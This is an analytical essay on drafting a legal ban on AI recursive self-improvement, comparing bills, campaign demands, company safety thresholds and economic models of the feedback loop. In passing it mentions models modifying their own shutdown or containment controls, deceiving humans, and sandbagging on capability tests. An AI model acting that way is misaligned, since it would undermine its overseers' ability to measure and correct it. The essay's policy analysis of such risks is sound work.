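# Defining a Ban on Recursive Self-Improvement by Activities or by Outcomes

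## Why recursive self-improvement is hard to write into law

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are then better at helping to build the next ones. If the loop ran fast enough, AI progress would become much faster than it has been historically, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. RSI was a thought experiment for decades, but in 2026 the leading AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI already does, and lawmakers have introduced bills to stop the loop before it is complete.

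The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

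Good started from a machine that beats people at everything, but the loop that companies now describe needs only systems capable enough at parts of AI research to speed up the whole. Definitions of RSI differ in how much they require. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) takes the strict view that RSI means a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* requires only that a system improve its own architecture, training process or code, and then use the improved version to improve further.

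What a ban would cover depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement (RSI). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban using the loosest definition of RSI would therefore outlaw ordinary industry practice. A ban using the strictest definition would forbid something no company has yet done, and would start to apply only at the moment its supporters most fear.

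### Who does the work in late 2026

The basic loop has five steps. Someone proposes an idea for a better model, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and judges the result. The company then trains its next model with the ideas that worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds other jobs, such as writing evaluations and catching bugs or unsafe behaviour during training, and warns that a failure anywhere can hold up the whole loop. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement).

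AI is weakest at the first step. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Anthropic got a better result in April 2026, when its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Both tests had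 a measurable target, so having one can't fully explain why the results differed. The reason may be how much invention each problem required.

Writing code is the step that AI has most visibly taken over. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no person typed. But the number of lines doesn't directly measure productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

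Agents also run many of the experiments, with people directing them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Humans still do most of the work of judging results, though Anthropic has tried to measure how long that will last. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The second result is better evidence of whether a company could hand the judging over to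 models, because the first set was selected for human mistakes.

Agents increasingly monitor and repair the runs that train the next model, but people at OpenAI still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) also introduced a single measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the measured work. Claude also did the rating, which is a good reason to distrust the exact level. The rise is harder to dismiss, unless Claude's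 ratings became more generous over those six months.

### One improvement, or an improvement to the improving

Not every gain that AI makes in AI research leads to further gains. Each time Anthropic releases a model, its staff ask the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading these multiples as real-world training speedups. The gains are also bounded, because the goal is fixed, the code can be made only so much faster, and the small system it trains is no better than before at speeding up code.

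Suppose a model takes 100 days to build, and an AI finds a trick that saves ten of them. The next model takes 90 days, and so does every model after that. Suppose instead that each new model can do enough research to cut a tenth from the time its successor needs. The models then take 100 days, 90, 81 and so on, and the eleventh takes about 35. Only this second kind of gain compounds, which is why it worries people. Real companies do meet bottlenecks, scarce inputs that hold back progress however much of everything else they add. Human review of code has already become one at Anthropic.

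Ordinary software work and improvements to the process that makes new models can look identical at the time, which makes a ban hard to draft. If an engineer merges a speed trick from the test into the code that trains the next Claude, it becomes an improvement to that process, even though the engineer has done nothing different. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, work that would normally have taken two to three days. This repaired the system that makes new models, but it was also ordinary maintenance of a kind that any software company does every week.

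### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (November 2026) finds another weakness in the phrase when he asks what exactly the "self" is. He disputes the inference that better coding will lead to runaway improvement. He attributes much of the recent progress in code and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check automatically. Getting better at checkable tasks, he argues, does not make a model better at choosing the tasks or at noticing that an approach has failed. Many copies of one model, with the same training and no fresh signal from outside, would behave like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. He cites a summer 2026 experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not change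 course when an approach had plainly failed.

Read as a forecast, this has an obvious reply, which *When AI builds itself* had already made. Most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never learns to pick problems, each researcher who picks them now directs far more work than before. Salvaggio's evidence also covers only one summer's models, and the field changes a lot in a few months.

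What counts as the "self" is a bigger problem for drafting a ban than for forecasting. AI companies improve a system of models, training code, data, computers and the staff who decide what to try, and no model in it rebuilds itself. A statute that defines the "self" as a single model would therefore miss nearly all the improvement now happening. If it defines the "self" as the company, it would cover any firm that uses its products to make better products, including chip designers whose engineers use computers containing their employer's chips.

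### What a prohibition has to do

A legislature that punishes people must tell them beforehand what not to do. American courts refuse to enforce criminal statutes so vague that an ordinary person cannot tell what they forbid, and European human rights law requires that people be able to foresee what counts as an offence. RSI fits this requirement badly because it results from the combined work of many people, and no one person's act amounts to it. One engineer has an agent fix a crashed job. Another has agents try forty versions of an experiment overnight, and a manager reads the summary and picks one. All of them have acted lawfully and probably sensibly, and a law against contributing to RSI would not tell them what to do differently.

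Recursive self-improvement is also hard to write into law because nobody knows, when developers make a fix, whether it belongs to a compounding loop. That depends on whether the next model turns out to be better at AI research.

So the drafter has to regulate a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the law is meant to control. Traffic law offers a model for each of the main options.

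An activity-based ban prohibits conduct regardless of its results, just as a speed limit applies even on an empty road. Such a rule might forbid a company from giving a research engineer's job to an AI system, whatever follows from it. A capability-based ban would instead prohibit having a model able to do AI research at some stated level, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

An outcome-based ban is closest to liability for car crashes, which applies only after a crash and largely regardless of whether speed or bald tyres caused it. For RSI, the equivalent of a crash would be a measured result, such as AI progress running at twice its former pace. A limit of this sort is a speedup threshold, and the earlier pace is its baseline. (A speedup threshold applies to the combined result of a company's work, unlike a speed limit, which applies to what one driver does.) Crash victims can collect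 damages afterwards, but no company could pay for losing control of an intelligence explosion. Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters poorly when the injurer could never pay for the whole harm. An outcome rule for RSI would therefore have to act early, as a trigger, meaning a finding that brings a duty into force, such as a duty to stop.

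Scholars of regulation have long compared rules on means with rules on results. Rules on means are easier to check and make it clear what firms must do, but they can lock in a technique and let firms follow the letter of the rule without serving its purpose. Rules on results let firms choose their own methods, but work only as well as the results can be measured. As a rough guide, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), suggest that regulators should prescribe means where firms are much alike, and results where they can measure them at reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, regulators should require firms to write and follow their own safety plans. New Zealand ran into the measurement problem after it adopted a building code in the early 1990s that set performance goals instead of prescribing methods. Years later, owners found that thousands of new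 homes let in water. Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), attributed the failures to weak accountability.

RSI does not easily meet either of the first two conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the result is hard to measure even with unusual access. The means also keep changing. A list of the tasks that Claude led at Anthropic would have been almost empty in February 2026, but by August such tasks made up a quarter of the work. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems may make progress by routes that do not resemble human research at all, which its own catalogue of tasks would miss because it is based on how people work. A statute built on such a catalogue would have the same problem.

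## The definitions already in bills and company policies

A drafter can define a ban on recursive self-improvement by an activity, a capability or an outcome, or can just name the phenomenon and leave a regulator or a court to decide what it covers. The proposals in Congress, the campaigners' demands and the AI companies' safety policies include all four approaches, sometimes within one document.

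### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed proposal is S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent systems, ban systems that show certain warning traits, and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though a few employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

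Under the Sanders ban, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Both tests concern what the system can do, so the ban is capability-based.

The sponsors appear to have raised the threshold for coverage while drafting the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from before the bill's introduction, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A model that programs, translates and drafts contracts as well as a competent professional arguably meets that standard, so the wording might have outlawed products already on sale. Reports of the introduced bill describe only systems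 that exceed human performance. That still leaves open which humans are the benchmark, since a system could beat the average adult at most tasks and lose to the best specialist at nearly all of them.

A different difficulty with the second test is that evaluators cannot safely let a system try to disempower humanity to see whether it can. They would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities, such as hacking and long-range planning, and then argue about whether those abilities together would be enough.

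Neither test depends on how a company builds its systems. A company could hand its entire research programme to AI without breaking this part of the law until it had a superintelligence. The ban on warning traits is meant to apply before then.

### The precursor clause

Del Schlangen quotes the part of the bill most relevant to RSI in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill covers six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would prohibit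 anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six.

The bill's definition of deployment includes internal use. Any law on RSI needs to cover internal use, because a company can run the loop for months on models it never releases, and a law about products would not apply to them. But the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the first trait on the list has to serve as the definition.

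Schlangen objects that this trait already describes models in use. The sponsors wrote in the press release announcing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the bill would forbid the leading companies to possess systems they already have. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

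A defence lawyer would reply that the clause refers to automating the *process* of AI research and development, and that a process people still direct has not been automated. Even at Anthropic, Claude led only about a quarter of the work in August 2026, and always under supervision. American courts generally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they would give a press release little weight beside the text. So the word "automate" may well not cover current models. But the same reading would also exclude a system that did 95% of the work, and the clause would then cover that system only if the words "greatly accelerate" did.

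That phrase needs a number and a baseline, and the clause has neither. METR estimated, in a figure Schlangen cites, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's part in the research. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling is "great", and about whether to compare the company with its own past or with a hypothetical laboratory that uses no AI.

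The severe penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen also points out that criminal liability extends to reckless violations. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an engineer knew a model had a forbidden trait. They might only need to show that the engineer had read METR's report and kept working.

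Schlangen's broader complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they could do before they have done any harm, is weaker. Laws against possessing nerve agents do the same, because by the time someone has used the agent it is too late. The difference is that a chemist can test whether a flask contains sarin, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a system could greatly accelerate research.

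Casar told reporters at the bill's launch that it would not pause all AI systems, but this does not settle what the precursor clause covers, because he was talking about the pause and spoke two months before Schlangen's article. The sponsors' documents suggest a better answer. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary lists self-modification among the warning signs. Under the earlier one-page summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which assumes that some systems will have them. If a precursor trait only triggered oversight by the regulator, it would not be a problem that today's models had one. Schlangen's objection matters because the bill uses such a loose description to define a crime.

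### The pause on large training runs

The pause would start at once and last until the new department had a full staff and clear rules. It would cover advanced AI systems, which the section-by-section summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

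This part of the bill applies to an activity, training above a certain size, and uses size as a proxy for capability. Size has a great advantage over the precursor traits because a company can estimate before it starts how many operations a training run will take, from the number of chips and the hours it plans to run them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds the same figure. The threshold is not high for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many operations.

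However, a size limit restricts only the last step of RSI, the large training run. AI agents can propose ideas, write code and run thousands of small experiments without any one run coming near 10^25 operations. If the pause covers only large runs, this research would continue, and when the pause ended, companies would have a stock of improvements to try in their next big model. Some of those improvements would also weaken the limit. Suppose a model of a given ability takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a year of research halves that amount. A company could then train an equally able model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations, which wouldn't require the department's permission.

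The condition for ending the pause is also odd, because it has little to do with whether anyone has learned to build advanced AI safely. Congress sets the department's funding, so if it disliked the rules, it could keep the department short of staff and the pause in force indefinitely. If it disliked the pause, it could fill the posts quickly and press for weak rules.

### Casar's "skinny bill" and Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

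Casar has since proposed something narrower. In early November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview that the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" aimed at RSI alone, which he thought might win some Republican support. He argued that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control of the situation. Reason reports that when asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

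That act does not define RSI, so the reference leads back to the first precursor trait. Schlangen's objection would also apply to a skinny bill that consisted of this trait alone, and the definition would matter even more because the bill would contain little else. Casar's two formulations also call for different laws. "Ban RSI" suggests prohibiting the loop itself, and therefore some conduct or some kind of model. Not letting it go "unabated" suggests limiting its pace, which would require measuring an outcome. His potential Republican allies could easily support one and oppose the other.

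Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that explicitly names recursive self-improvement. It would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in late September, before introducing it.

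The first of these prohibitions raises the problem of the "self". Read literally, it would cover almost nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI does, but if a court read it to include any company whose models help build their successors, it would cover the whole industry. The agency could settle the question through its power to approve "the activity", but it would first have to define the activity, so Congress would have left the agency the hardest part of the drafting.

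The second prohibition is much easier to apply. A change to a shutdown control is an event that engineers can log, and a regulator could find out whether a model or a person made the change and whether anyone had authorised it. But such a change is only loosely connected to acceleration. An AI system could make research ten times faster without changing its own shutdown control.

Khanna's criminal penalties are even clearer. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An employee can recognise these acts before committing them. For the deployment offence, prosecutors would have to prove knowledge, which is a higher standard than the recklessness that is enough under the Sanders–Casar bill. Khanna would also include one true outcome rule, making it a crime against humanity to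 deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, but this would come too late to control RSI.

Khanna says he based his bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR. It would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and they would report directly to the agency, which would license both training and deployment. The auditing provision may be the most useful part of the plan for someone drafting an RSI ban, even though it bans nothing, because auditors with that kind of access could collect the evidence that any definition of RSI would need, whether it concerned who does the work or how fast the models improve.

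### What the campaigners want to stop

The Ban RSI campaign's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* defines RSI very loosely, as AI doing the work of building more powerful AI. The ban it proposes is much narrower. Large AI companies could keep using today's AI systems for research, but could use more powerful ones only to monitor AI and to study how to make it safer "in ways that clearly don't make it more powerful".

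This is an activity-based ban that forbids using a model for AI research if the model's capability is above a set line. The campaign suggests setting that line by cost and by score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. It recognizes that a company might sandbag, meaning have a model underperform on the tests on purpose to stay below the line. To enforce the rule, the campaign would require stronger models to have safeguards against doing AI research, like the ones that stop them from helping with hacking. Testers would attack the safeguards to verify that they work. The safeguards would apply to use inside the company as well as by customers.

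The campaign's rule is well aimed because it would forbid a company from using each new model to help develop the next, and gains in AI research compound only if a company does this. A company could still build a better model and sell it to hospitals and law firms, as long as its researchers kept using the older one.

The campaign also claims that progress would continue at its present pace without getting faster. This is harder to believe, because it assumes that better models are the only thing speeding up research. OpenAI was using about three agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. Under the rule, OpenAI could use thirty with the same permitted model if it had enough computers. Engineers would also find better ways to organise the agents. The rule might well prevent an intelligence explosion and still allow a considerable speedup.

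A law that drew the line at "today's level" would also have to define that level by naming a score or a list of models. If Congress took a year to pass the law and then chose the best models available on the day of enactment, the line would be a year's progress above the one the marchers had in mind. Ban RSI chose the present level because companies and governments can easily agree on it, and nobody has shown that the danger begins just above it. The campaign argues against waiting for superhuman AI on the grounds that "Nobody knows where the edge is". That is a fair criticism of the superintelligence definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, and a good reason to accept a somewhat arbitrary line that people can identify.

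The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has asked for a vaguer limit. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. Brakel repeated a proposal from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit the use of RSI at once, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. Brakel also wanted more investment in hardware verification, technology that could support a future agreement involving both the United States and China.

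Brakel does not define RSI, and "limit" could mean anything from a cap to a near-total ban. That is not much of a fault in a political statement, because people who disagree about where the line belongs can all support it, which is presumably part of its purpose. A drafter could take from it mainly a demanding condition for lifting the restriction. Khanna's ban would end when an agency approved the activity, and the Sanders–Casar pause would end when a department had staff and rules. Brakel's limit would last until scientists had solved a problem, and someone would need the authority to declare it solved.

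### The thresholds in company policies

AI companies started writing definitions of this kind before Congress did. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development. The companies' safety policies make such promises specific. Each policy lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them.

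The 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included thresholds for AI research. These were of two types: role thresholds, which concern whether a model could do the job of some person or team, and rate thresholds, which concern how fast AI progress has become.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy combined automating AI research and accelerating AI progress in a single threshold in October 2024, then separated them in March 2025. A model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher threshold required a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by growth in effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in methods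 that get more out of the same computing power.

Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. The threshold required two years of such growth, 35 × 35 or roughly a thousandfold, to happen in one year. Growth of 70-fold in a year would be only about 1.2 times the earlier pace, because each year's growth multiplies the last, but a drafter could easily mistake it for double. A law that set its limit at "twice the annual growth" would therefore apply at a small fraction of the acceleration Anthropic had in mind. The threshold also referred to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, so a rival's progress could trigger it.

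OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closest to a working definition of RSI itself. A model reached the lower threshold, "High", if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The upper threshold, "Critical", applied to a model capable of recursively self-improving, which OpenAI equated with fully automated AI research and development. This threshold could be met by either an agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example was a generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

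OpenAI called the research scientist a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging one. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before it met the test. The waiting period protects against false alarms from one lucky month, but it also uses up time in which a regulator might have acted.

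The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had the same pair of thresholds, one for what a model can do and one for what has already happened. A model reached the first if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reached the second if the company had used it to accelerate AI development and progress had become substantially faster as a result, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The bills lack the condition about cost, which is sensible because a system that could replace a research team only at a hundred times the team's salaries would change very little.

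The role thresholds at all three companies describe jobs, but they are rules about capability. Anthropic could have reached its lower threshold while still employing all of its entry-level researchers. A legislator who wanted to stop companies from handing those jobs to AI would have to change "can automate" to "has automated".

The companies' rate thresholds differ. Anthropic's baseline is 2018 to 2024, Google DeepMind's is 2020 to 2024, and OpenAI's is 2024 alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose a doubling and OpenAI a fivefold gain, and each company uses a different unit. A company could double its pace by Google DeepMind's measure and still be far from OpenAI's upper threshold. A legislature could settle these differences by choosing numbers, but the phrase "greatly accelerate" doesn't include a number to debate.

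None of these policies is a ban. At most of the thresholds, a company had to protect its models better against theft, and Anthropic also had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. The exception was OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company promised to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, but OpenAI would decide whether a model had reached the threshold and which safeguards were adequate. The companies can also rewrite the policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and separated the steps it would take by itself from those it recommended to the whole industry. A statute that borrowed one of these thresholds should therefore quote its wording, because if the statute referred to the company's current policy,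 the company could change the law by rewriting the policy.

Copying the companies' wording into a ban is also risky. The companies chose these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, so a false alarm would mean some expense and paperwork. Under a ban, one could shut down a research programme or send someone to prison.

In the table below, the only numerical limits on the pace of AI progress are in the companies' policies, and only the Ban RSI campaign would prohibit using AI for AI research.

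| Text | Clause | Attaches to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent systems | Capability | Permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Capability | Ban, including on possession and internal use |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training with 10^25 or more operations | Activity | Pause until a department has staff and rules |
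| Casar's "skinny bill" | RSI | Undefined phenomenon | Restriction until there is better control |
| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively self-improve | Undefined phenomenon | Ban until guardrails exist and an agency approves |
| Khanna's bill | Models that change their own objectives or controls | Activity (by the model) | Same |
| Khanna's bill | Staff who disable safeguards | Activity | Criminal penalties |
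| Khanna's bill | Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations | Outcome | Crime against humanity |
| Ban RSI | Using models above today's level for AI research | Activity, with a capability line | Ban, with exemptions for monitoring and safety research |
| Future of Life Institute | Use of RSI | Undefined phenomenon | Limit until research makes it safe |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher | Capability | Safeguards |
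| Anthropic, 2025 | Two years of progress in one | Outcome, observed or projected | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An assistant's worth of uplift for every researcher | Capability | Safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Superhuman research scientist | Capability | Halt until safeguards are adequate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A generational gain in a fifth of the time | Outcome | Same |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automating any AI research team at similar cost | Capability | Safeguards |
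| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate | Outcome | Safeguards |

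## Working out which inputs drive the acceleration

Every activity-based ban depends on a theory of what makes AI progress faster. The Ban RSI campaign would keep stronger models out of AI research because it expects better models to speed the research up. The Sanders–Casar pause is based on the assumption that large training runs are the step worth stopping. If a ban's theory is wrong, companies can obey the law and still speed up AI progress.

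Economists have tried to express the theory in equations and estimate the values in them. They mostly agree on the structure of the feedback loop but disagree about how strong it is and whether a shortage of computing power would stop it. The available data can't settle either question.

### The feedback condition

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of computers. The research raises software efficiency, meaning the useful work the company gets from each unit of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

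But improvements also get harder to find. For example, deleting duplicated text from training data is an easy gain that developers can make only once (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Economists summarise the balance between these two effects in a number called *r*. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

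Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, total research has to grow only about 1.4-fold to double efficiency again, and the workforce is now twice as large, so the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple each time while the workforce only doubles, so the next doublings take 24 months and then 48. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. Without extra computers or people, progress therefore accelerates only when *r* is greater than 1.

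How far *r* is above 1 also matters. If *r* were 1.07 and the first doubling took a year, each later doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before, and ten doublings would take a little over eight years instead of ten. The start could still be abrupt, because AI might supply far more research labour than the people it replaced. Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, treat this initial jump separately from *r* in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They also estimate how far software is from its limits, where the loop has to stop whatever *r* is.

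### Estimates of *r*

No company has handed all its research to AI, so nobody can measure *r* directly. Tadepalli, of the policy research group GovAI, estimates it from years when people did most of the research. Efficiency grew roughly 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies grew roughly 2.4-fold. Comparing those growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli also collects other estimates, including 0.83 based on computer chess and 1.89 based on language models.

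The central estimates are fairly close, but Tadepalli's range and Davidson and Houlden's both include a loop that dies out and one that keeps accelerating. The main weakness is the efficiency measurement. According to Tadepalli's preferred source, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, but the true figure could be from 1.5-fold to nearly sevenfold. That source covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022, so the ratio compares different periods.

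Tadepalli adds a condition for companies where AI can't yet do every research task. The tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, however cheap the automated ones become, so AI also has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's central estimate for this condition is 3.45, above the required 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully half the time. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that AI could not yet do.

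That seems generous, because the calculation uses 96 tasks that METR could time skilled professionals doing. Deciding what a laboratory should work on next is not obviously that kind of task.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli therefore concludes that regulators who want to slow AI could restrict gains in efficiency before gains in capability. At the central estimate, cutting the returns on efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

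A drafter could do little with this advice. Six percent is far smaller than the error in the estimate, so no regulator could tell whether the restriction had worked. Tadepalli also counts doing a task better, not just more cheaply, as a gain in efficiency. The activities that raise efficiency therefore include most AI research and the engineering that makes chatbots cheaper to run.

### How strong the loop is now

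In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do much of the work. In this loop, more efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. They multiply the strengths of these links, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. One weak link can keep the product below 1, so even full automation of AI research would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

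Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to keep going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high.

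The average may hide a recent change, though. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A legislature reassured by the 9% average could find it out of date by the time a law took effect.

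### Whether computing power would hold it back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI supplied a million extra researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips. Or they might choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and find ways to reduce the computing each one needs.

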